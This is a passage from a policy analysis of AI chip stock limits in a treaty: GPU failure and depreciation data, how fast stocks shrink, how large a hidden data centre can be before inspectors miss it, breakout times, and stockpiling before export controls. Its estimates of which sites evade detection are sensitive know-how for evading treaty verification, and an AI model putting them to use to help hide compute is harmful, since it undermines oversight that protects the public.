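The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total instead of 35%, but its counts add up to 419. TrendForce relayed a projection of 27% over three years, and a SpaceDaily news story called the 9% an annual failure rate.

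Most of these interruptions probably did not destroy a chip. The GPUs worked in sync, so an error in one could stop the whole job, even if a restart cleared the error. Recent Nvidia chips can swap a bad row of memory for a spare one (row-remapping). Meta's software handled nearly every interruption automatically, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. These counts do not show how many GPUs Meta scrapped.

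Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory faults caused 155 of the 678 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. With eight GPUs per server, these two kinds of fault together occurred at a rate of about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. The improvement came partly from fixing particular faults and partly from isolating misbehaving GPUs more aggressively, which reduces interruptions without making chips last longer. A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 numerical errors to seven servers.

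*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives a rare count of GPU replacements. The operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced six GPUs, at annual rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. Those rates imply that four of the six were A100s and two were H100s. With only two replacements, the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year.

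Delta's chips were probably under less strain than Meta's. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the A100s averaged 51% utilisation and the H100s 41%, and that liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. On the H100s, built-in recovery handled 92% of the memory errors that ordinary error correction could not fix. Staff replaced GPUs only when recovery repeatedly failed.

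The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 older GPUs, or 22%, failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers over 100,000 GPU-years, which makes the failure rate roughly 4% a year. The failures indicated bad resistors on the GPU boards, and many came after about three and a half years, so the rate varied greatly over time.

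| Fleet | What the operator counted | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (H100) | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9.1% |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | About 3% |
| Titan, older GPUs | GPUs with a first serious failure | About 4% |
| Delta (A100) | Replaced GPUs | 0.36% |
| Delta (H100) | Replaced GPUs | 0.82% |

The GPUs in Titan's successor, Summit, were more reliable. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers its 27,756 GPUs from January 2020 to May 2022. Only 112 had a double-bit memory error, the kind that ends a job. Of the 33 GPUs that had more than one, operators decommissioned 11. They may have scrapped others for different faults, but these 11 were only about 0.04% of the fleet.

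IBM reported a much higher hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If all the failures had been permanent, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware each year. But many of them only needed a repair by the vendor, and the rate includes hardware other than GPUs.

### Physical failure and economic retirement

Owners often stop using chips that still work. Google's cloud service withdrew the last of its Nvidia P100s in September 2026, ten years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's cloud service withdrew the V100 eight years after its launch. Zeoli writes that chip failure was not the reason in either case. He also cites Google's infrastructure chief, who said in 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilisation. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server,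 according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026).

These reports show that chips can last that long, but not what share of them do. A company could have eight-year-old TPUs in service even if half of the original batch had failed. But the reports are evidence against the popular claim that a heavily used GPU lasts one to three years. Tom's Hardware published that claim, citing an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to what looks like a paid interview for investors, where sources have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

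Chips become obsolete for the most demanding work well before they fail. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each type of chip to train models that ranked among the ten largest at publication. For the V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years. After that, owners can still use the chips to run finished models or train smaller ones.

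Investors are arguing over how many years companies should spread the cost of their servers across in their accounts. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so a longer period raises reported profits. The table shows the period each company uses for most of its servers, except that Amazon's five years applies only to a subset.

| Company | Depreciation period | Last change |
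|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | Down from 6 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Oracle | 5 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |

The Amazon and Meta figures come from company filings, which Hudson Labs compiled in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) gives the periods for Microsoft and Oracle, and INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick* gives the period for Alphabet. Alphabet last changed its period in 2023, according to its annual reports.

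On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its depreciation period and Meta lengthened its own, though neither period measures when chips break. The changes raised Amazon's depreciation expense for the year by $1.4 billion and lowered Meta's by $2.9 billion. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, as Clapham (2025) notes in *Amazon's AI Reality Check*.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks the depreciation periods are far too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) also argues that GPUs stay useful for much longer than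 the critics claim. Rajgopal thinks that even if old chips work perfectly well, this doesn't prove the accounting is right.

Much of this dispute matters little for a stock limit, because an owner deciding whether to switch off a chip has already paid for it and only needs to cover its running costs. Fortune (2026) describes a test that also counts the purchase price and the cost of capital, so that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers all three. Zeoli estimates that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. An A100 could therefore be a poor investment by Burry's standards and still be well worth keeping.

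### How long a stock would take to shrink

If a constant share of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the stock follows the same formula as radioactive decay:

S(t) = S(0) × exp(−λt)

Here S(0) is the starting stock, t is the number of years and λ is the yearly failure rate. The half-life is ln(2) / λ, or about 0.693 / λ. A stock that starts at twice the limit reaches the limit after one half-life.

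| Failure rate | Half-life | Stock left after five years | Time to fall from 5 million to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 54 years |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 64% | 18 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 8 years |

The first two rates match Meta's interruption records, so they are probably too high for permanent failures. The third, 20% a year, corresponds to the average life of five years used in Amazon's accounts. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the last column shows how long it would take to comply with a limit of one million through ageing alone. Even at 20% a year, Google would not comply until the mid-2030s.

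Chips may not fail at a constant rate, as Titan's resistors showed. Suppose instead that every chip lasted exactly six years. The world's stock is young because purchases have grown so fast. Zeoli calculates that if purchases grew 50% a year, 61% of chips would be no more than two years old. If sales of new chips then stopped, 77% of the stock would still be working after three years, half after about four and a half, and none after six. Under these assumptions, a treaty that relied on ageing would shrink the stock most slowly in its first years.

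One way owners could slow the process is to store some of their chips. Suppose an owner has twice as many chips as the limit allows, runs half of them and keeps the rest as spares. If stored chips do not fail and 9% of running chips fail each year, the total would take 11 years to fall to the limit, instead of 7.7 years with every chip running. The owner would have the same number of chips running throughout. Large operators already keep some spares. Salpekar and colleagues describe reserving a few GPUs to take over when others fail, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need about 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time.

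Repair could matter even more. If technicians could fix two thirds of the chips that failed, a 9% failure rate would become a 3% loss rate, and the half-life would rise from 7.7 years to 23. Titan's operators put their GPUs through three rounds of rework because of bad resistors.

Better cooling probably helps too. In Titan, GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom, and Goedecke points out that cold air came in from below. *SSH-Net* (2026) confirms the difference in a reanalysis. The evidence on lighter use is mixed. Oles and colleagues linked memory errors on Summit to heavy power use but not to higher temperatures. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which covers 10,693 GPUs in three other supercomputers, found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or utilisation. Running chips more gently might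 therefore do little to prevent memory errors.

A limit would also lead owners to keep many old chips they would otherwise have scrapped, because those chips would become more valuable as computing power grew scarce. In 2024, Amazon retired some equipment early, which added $920 million to its depreciation in one quarter, according to Deep Quarry. It would have much less reason to do that if it could not buy replacements. Retirement rates recorded while companies could buy chips freely are therefore likely to overstate attrition under a limit.

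### What ageing could do for a treaty

Ageing appeals to negotiators because governments would not have to force anyone to destroy working chips. It could achieve a small cut. A stock 10% above its limit would fall to that limit in about a year if 9% of chips failed each year, or in just over three years if 3% did. Ageing could not deliver the much steeper cuts needed to offset better algorithms.

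Even a small reduction in the stock depends on restricting replacement. If the world now has about 52 million H100-equivalents, a 9% annual failure rate would remove 4.7 million a year. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace its TPUs could replace a year's losses in about seven months. The failure rate also determines how large a stock a production limit would eventually allow. If production were limited to one million chips a year, the stock would level off at 5 million if 20% failed annually, but at 33 million if only 3% did. Negotiators who assumed that chips last only a few years could therefore set the limit much too high.

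The strictest limit would be a ban on making AI chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which hosts the draft treaty, discusses a ban as a fallback if governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. The drafters prefer to let production continue because new chips would be useful for permitted work.

The other hope is that ageing would leave a hidden project short of chips if it could not buy new ones. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion expected most of its GPUs to break within five years, which would require a failure rate of at least 14% a year. At 9%, a project that began with 100,000 GPUs would still have 64,000 after five years, and at 3% it would have 86,000. A secret site might lose GPUs faster than Meta because it could not send them back to the manufacturer and might have poor cooling. But it could slow these losses by leaving most of its chips switched off until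 it needed them.

A project to train one large model would finish long before its chips wore out. At half of peak speed, 100,000 H100s need 23 days to do 10^26 FLOP. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a job of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes, and that older recovery methods would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. The run would then take 53 days, and at a 9% annual failure rate the project would lose little more than 1% of its chips in that time.

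Over a longer period, ageing would weaken a hidden project relative to everyone else only if legal owners could replace their chips. Suppose legal owners keep their stock at one million chips while 100,000 hidden chips fail at 9% a year. After five years, the hidden stock would have fallen from 10% of the legal stock to 6.4%. If legal owners could not replace their chips, and theirs failed at the same rate, the share would stay at 10%.

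## Hidden reserves and how fast a party could break out

A hidden reserve of chips would wear out slowly, so inspectors would have to find it. Their chances of finding it depend mainly on the size of the site.

### How small a site can be before inspectors miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, which together address three problems: misuse of monitored chips, diversion of new chips, and chips that are already hidden. They asked whether the proposed policies would still work as smaller sites became dangerous, and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Two of the eight proposals contain no measures for finding hidden chips.

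Their estimates rest on power use and on cooling equipment, which is what most distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
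| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building stands out in a satellite image. Electricity records also help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which inspectors could check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power too.

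They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

The evidence for the 10,000 line is thin. It comes from one open-source project, a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000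 industrial buildings, inspectors would have to visit 1,000 buildings that weren't data centres.

Inspectors would also use evidence other than images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, news reports, social media posts and visits to suspect sites, but expects these to work poorly against a well-hidden data centre with strong security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies, whistleblowers and interviews. These probably offer the best chance of finding a large site that is deliberately hidden, because it would need many staff and any of them might talk. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how often these methods would work.

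Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest a rough upper bound of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, because they think about that many would remain without a traceable owner. This bound seems too low. A government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company, and the world's stock has grown a great deal since the end of 2025, the date of their ownership figures.

More efficient chips will also let a party hide more computing power at a site of the same size, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment rather than computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a trend of computing power per watt growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s. A treaty that tracked every new chip would largely avoid this problem, since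 a hidden reserve would contain only old ones.

Several proposals set their limits well below the size of cluster that satellites can reliably find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would regulate computing above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and prohibit it above about 10,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. Satellites might help enforce the prohibitions, but a regulator would need other ways to find an unlicensed cluster of 100 or 1,000 chips.

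### Calculating breakout time

For a training run, breakout time is the time to assemble the chips plus the time to train the model:

T = A + C / (N × s × u)

Here A is the assembly time, C is the computation the run needs in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip, and u is the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. A hidden site would probably have lower utilisation than a commercial one, so the examples below assume 40% rather than 50%.

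At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would need 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP and 146 days to do 5 × 10^26. The table gives training times for other reserves, including the time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
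| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 293 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 146 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 29 days |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Kaplan, these include some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. backslashN relays a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. A reserve of 100,000 H100s, which might escape detection, could therefore do the computation for any one of these models in a month.

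Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the company's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the same reserve would need 88 days to match Fable and 14 months to match its successor. But Nesov also guessed that methods developed in 2026 have cut the computation needed by a factor of about three, which would reduce the time for Fable to 29 days.

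Assembly can take longer than training. xAI said that it built its first cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in Memphis, in 122 days, with no need for secrecy. However, a cheating party could assemble its cluster before deciding to train anything, and assembly would then add nothing to the breakout time. Negotiators should probably assume that A is zero for a hidden cluster.

The formula leaves out the research that precedes a successful run. Kaplan's figure is for training the models, and a party without Anthropic's methods would first need to run many experiments. But a party that already had a strong model could skip pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement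 learning can evidently improve a model a good deal without better pretraining. This may be why the draft by Scher and colleagues bans such later training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a whole run. The 100,000 hidden H100s could do that much in 42 minutes.

Better algorithms also reduce C every year. If they improve threefold annually, work that would take 10,000 chips 293 days today could take them 33 days two years from now.

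### Hidden, seized and restored chips

A hidden reserve is only one way to break out. A government could also expel the inspectors and seize chips it had declared, or restore chips disabled under the treaty.

Seizing declared chips would be easy to notice but fast. A country with a legal stock of one million H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days, if it could link them well enough to train one model. The challenge inspection procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues takes about six days even when the council agrees at once. A stock limit would help by reducing the number of chips a government can seize. At a limit of 100,000, the same run would take a month.

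How quickly a party could restore disabled chips depends on how inspectors had disabled them. Koopmanschap and Barten say one advantage of large monitored sites is that an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. The operator could presumably restore power from the same point, so switching the chips off would add almost nothing to the breakout time. Repairs would take longer if technicians had to fix each chip individually and could finish only 1,000 a day. If the cluster also had to stay the same size throughout the training run, the quickest plan would take 108 days, with 54 days to repair 54,000 chips and another 54 to train on them. The party would have to make or buy replacements for any chips that inspectors had destroyed.

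Time gained in any of these ways helps only if other countries notice and respond. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse that response or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A month is long enough for a diplomatic crisis or a military strike, but not for a rival to build its own data centres.

### The one-year standard in the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known use of breakout time in arms control is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. American officials estimated that, before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The negotiators aimed to extend that to at least a year. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, and for fifteen years it could keep at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Iran put about two thirds of its installed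 centrifuges into storage, where inspectors monitored them.

The calculation for Iran resembles the one for chips, with centrifuges in place of processors, but physics fixed the amount of work needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had a standard figure for the material in one bomb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and new methods could not cut the work of enriching that amount to a third each year. Inspectors also knew how many centrifuges Iran had declared, roughly what each could produce, and how much enriched uranium Iran already had.

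To estimate how fast a party could break out, governments would first have to agree on which AI capability is too dangerous, and then guess how much computation it takes to develop.

A one-year standard would also require a very low stock limit. At 40% utilisation, a party with about 8,000 H100s, counting both legal and hidden chips, would need a year to do 10^26 FLOP. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 40,000. American companies alone held at least 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A site with 8,000 H100s is also too small for satellites to find reliably, so even a country that declared no chips might have enough to break the standard. Negotiators who wanted a year's warning would probably have to restrict what declared chips can do, for example by slowing the links between them.

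The Iran deal also shows how quickly such a margin can shrink. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at a week or two. The one-year figure covered only declared plants, so inspectors also monitored uranium mills and the production of centrifuge parts to guard against secret ones, much as a chip treaty would have to monitor factories.

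### How the legal ceiling changes the value of a reserve

Breakout time measures how soon a party could finish a run, but a rival would also care how far behind it would finish. Suppose the treaty collapses when two countries each hold the legal maximum and one also has 100,000 hidden H100s. Both then use all their chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Legal ceiling for each country (H100s) | Honest country finishes after | Cheat finishes after | Cheat's lead |
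|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 14.0 hours | 13.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 2.9 days | 2.7 days | 6 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 293 days | 27 days | 266 days |

The hidden reserve is the same size in every row. With a ceiling of five million, it is hardly worth the risk of hiding, but with a ceiling of 10,000, it gives the cheating country a lead of nearly nine months. The lead would be longer if the honest country did not know the race had begun.

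*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies on this effect. One of its authors explained in an online discussion that a covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the 200 million would be used for AI research, so the covert project would have only 0.5% as much computing power for research. The author therefore expected it to progress very slowly.

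Half a million H100s could still do 10^26 FLOP in six days. A covert project could therefore reproduce a 2026 model quickly, yet fall steadily behind companies with 200 times its research capacity. The author's argument works if the danger lies in overtaking everyone else, but not if a model of some fixed ability is dangerous no matter who has it.

The size of the covert project is also an assumption. If the search in the scenario missed 1.5% of 200 million chips, three million would be missing, six times as many as the project is assumed to have. Most of these might be broken or scattered among small owners, but the estimate holds only if no government collects more than a sixth of them.

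Leaked research could help a covert project too, and Plan A would publish nearly all AI research. The same author gave this as another reason for preferring progress through hardware. A commenter who replied to backslashN thought Kaplan's disclosure weakened the plan because it suggests that frontier models need less computing power than the authors believed and that better algorithms are easier to find. The commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the authors had modelled and that the pause could not last as long.

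The authors expect that by 2040 lie detectors and better verification technology will establish that no covert project exists. The author who took part in the discussion thought the other side would very likely discover a project of this size even without these technologies, but was less sure of that. Both technologies would have to improve greatly first, so they are of little help to anyone negotiating a stock limit now.

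One reader countered that in a world with vast data centres and millions of robots, a secretly built AI might help its owners take over some of that equipment. In a world with few chips and robots, it would have to build almost everything itself, and others would notice. On this view, a low ceiling would increase the lead that hidden chips give but reduce what their owner could do with it. Which effect is larger depends on how much a very capable AI could achieve without factories or robots, and participants had only intuitions about that.

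### Threatening to destroy each other's chips

If countries cannot rule out hidden chips, they might try to deter one another from using them. In Plan A, the United States and China deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can halt or destroy the other's AI chips but must expect to lose its own in return. The name is based on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

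A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise an attack. Radar stations detect missiles, and each side knows the other's radar works. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who often disagree with one another. A government would have to decide whether a research result or a suspicious building justified wrecking both economies.

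The same critic pointed out that the two sides might not lose equally. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, China could gain from mutual destruction and might start it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. American politicians would anticipate this and refuse the arrangement. Chinese leaders might also refuse, because an erratic American president could use such a quick and bloodless weapon on a whim.

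Current holdings support the worry about unequal losses. At the end of 2025, American companies held about 14 times as much AI computing power as China had acquired legally, or nearly nine times as much if China's total includes the central estimate of smuggled chips. An equal ceiling would remove most of that difference, although one country could still depend more on each chip.

Before these two points came up, one author had replied to the critic's complaint that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. The author wrote that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better scheme if somebody proposed one. The author thought even the loose version would significantly improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it does not answer either later objection.

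A stock limit could make the trigger clearer, because both sides can photograph an undeclared site with 50,000 chips, while the danger of a new training method is a matter of judgement. But hidden chips would make mutual destruction less safe. If both countries destroyed every chip they knew about, a hidden reserve of 100,000, once trivial beside millions of legal chips, could become the largest AI cluster in the world. A party with such a reserve would have less to fear from mutual destruction and might even want to provoke it.

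### Whether fear of AI would deter cheating

One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that governments would want a covert project, arguing that if the United States and China were worried enough to dismantle the chip industry, both would be too frightened of AI to build it in secret. The reader added that nobody else could hide 100,000 GPUs, and that a country caught cheating in such a world would very likely be bombed.

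The reply, that frightened governments would only agree on a lower cap and then break that one too, may hold for small violations. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders, would have a strong reason not to build it. But that belief gives much less reason to avoid building a model slightly above the agreed limit, especially if negotiators had set the limit well below the level they thought dangerous. Small violations are also the hardest to detect, and each would make the next seem less frightening.

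A party would be most tempted to break the agreement if somebody found a very efficient way to build superintelligence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one commenter imagined that the American and Chinese governments both knew such a method and could each use it without the other finding out. The agreement would then last only if each held back while knowing that the other might not. The commenter called this "a significantly higher bar" than the level of concern needed to sign the agreement. A stock limit would give little protection in that case, because the chips allowed under any workable limit would be enough to use the method.

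## How buyers behaved before earlier controls took effect

A party could weaken a stock limit without hiding anything, by buying as many chips as it can after governments announce the limit and before it takes effect. Buyers did something like this before several earlier controls, though only some of the purchases are well documented.

| Goods | When buyers had warning | When the control took effect | Bought or ordered beforehand | Type of evidence |
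|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | Mid-2023 | October 2023 | $5 billion ordered | Press reports |
| Dutch chipmaking machines | Early 2023 | September 2023 | $3.2 billion delivered in eight months | Trade figures |
| High-bandwidth memory | August 2024 | December 2024 | 7 million stacks in about a month | Analysts' estimate |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 9 April 2025 | $16 billion ordered, $4.6 billion delivered | Press reports; company accounts |
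| Rented chips outside China | August 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Unknown | Press reports |

### Chinese orders for Nvidia chips

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first American restrictions. In August 2023, Data Center Dynamics reported, citing the Financial Times, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared a further ban. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for 2024. TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* quotes a dealer who said in July that nobody wanted to sell and that prices had already risen 20% to 30% in about a week.

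Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation for the orders, saying that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but four fifths of the order was for delivery the following year. Buyers stockpiling before a ban would be unlikely to wait that long unless Nvidia could not deliver sooner.

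The US government announced the new export rules in mid-October with 30 days' notice, and Nvidia tried to bring forward some of the 2024 deliveries. A week later, the government told Nvidia that the rules applied to its chips immediately. Lim (2023) reported in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* that this put more than $5 billion of orders in doubt.

According to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for the loss of Nvidia's H20 chips and asked the company for about a million of them, ideally by the end of May 2025. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported at least $16 billion in orders from Chinese companies between January and March. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* attributes the figure to two unnamed people.

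On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter before the change, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Buyers therefore wanted about $15.1 billion of H20s in total, and less than a third of that arrived before the licence requirement.

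### Memory, chip dies and machines

The clearest case of hoarding involves high-bandwidth memory, which China could barely make. The American plan to restrict it leaked in August 2024, and the government announced the rule on 2 December, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of 13 million that China obtained in all. They also write that Samsung exported as much as possible in "that one quarter", so some of the 7 million may have left before December. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that the 7 million stacks were probably worth over $1 billion.

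Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, so 7 million would supply about 860,000. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. Ordinary growth does not explain buying more than a year's supply of a component in a month. The 860,000 910Cs would have about as much computing power as 650,000 H100s, which is roughly Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

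Huawei also had a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. It got them from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that government officials put the number at more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. Each 910C contains two dies, and CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of the chips survived assembly. At that rate, the dies would yield between 750,000 and 1.1 million working chips.

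This was evasion of an existing ban rather than a rush to buy before a new one, but it matters for a baseline declaration. A company with a warehouse full of dies and memory might truthfully declare very few AI chips and then assemble hundreds of thousands, so a stock limit would have to count those parts too.

Chipmakers stockpiled machinery as well. China imported $3.2 billion of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands between January and August 2023, before Dutch controls took effect that September. This was up 96% on the year before, according to trade figures cited in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). CSIS reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, got enough Dutch lithography machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month. Yet it was making only about 20,000 wafers a month of its best chips, because it lacked American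 tools for other steps.

Patel and colleagues describe how buyers benefit when allies impose controls at different times. Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months late or never, and Chinese companies can order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. The memory maker CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, but Washington did not.

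### The 2026 rules

There is less evidence of a rush before the 2026 rules. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, until BIS closed this gap a year later. The Jakarta Post (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who thought such purchases were "very likely at scale", and Tom's Hardware (2026) repeats a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips. Neither article dates the purchases, so they don't show whether buying sped up before the gap closed.

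Anthropic argued in April 2025 that any pause in the Diffusion Rule would encourage more stockpiling. The purchases by subsidiaries somewhat support that argument. But Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and the figures in its comment cover H20s and chipmaking equipment, not purchases the Diffusion Rule would have stopped.

BIS issued the rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, giving three days' official notice before it took effect, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported the plan on 28 August. By 12 November, Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to three unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). These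 people attributed the rush to a scandal at Nvidia, which the companies feared would prompt new restrictions, but gave no quantities.

Once the rule was in force, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance moved part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). A stock limit that covered every make of chip would remove that option and make buying early more attractive.

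### Telling hoarding from ordinary demand

To measure hoarding, an analyst has to subtract what buyers would have bought anyway. That amount is very uncertain for the H20, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular low-cost model in January 2025 and other companies wanted chips to run it. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that attributed the surge in orders to DeepSeek, while Liu's article linked the orders to the expected ban.

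Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January, so the company made the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in about 73 days. The table compares these sales with three assumptions about ordinary demand.

| Assumed ordinary demand | Expected sales in 73 days | Excess |
|---|---|---|
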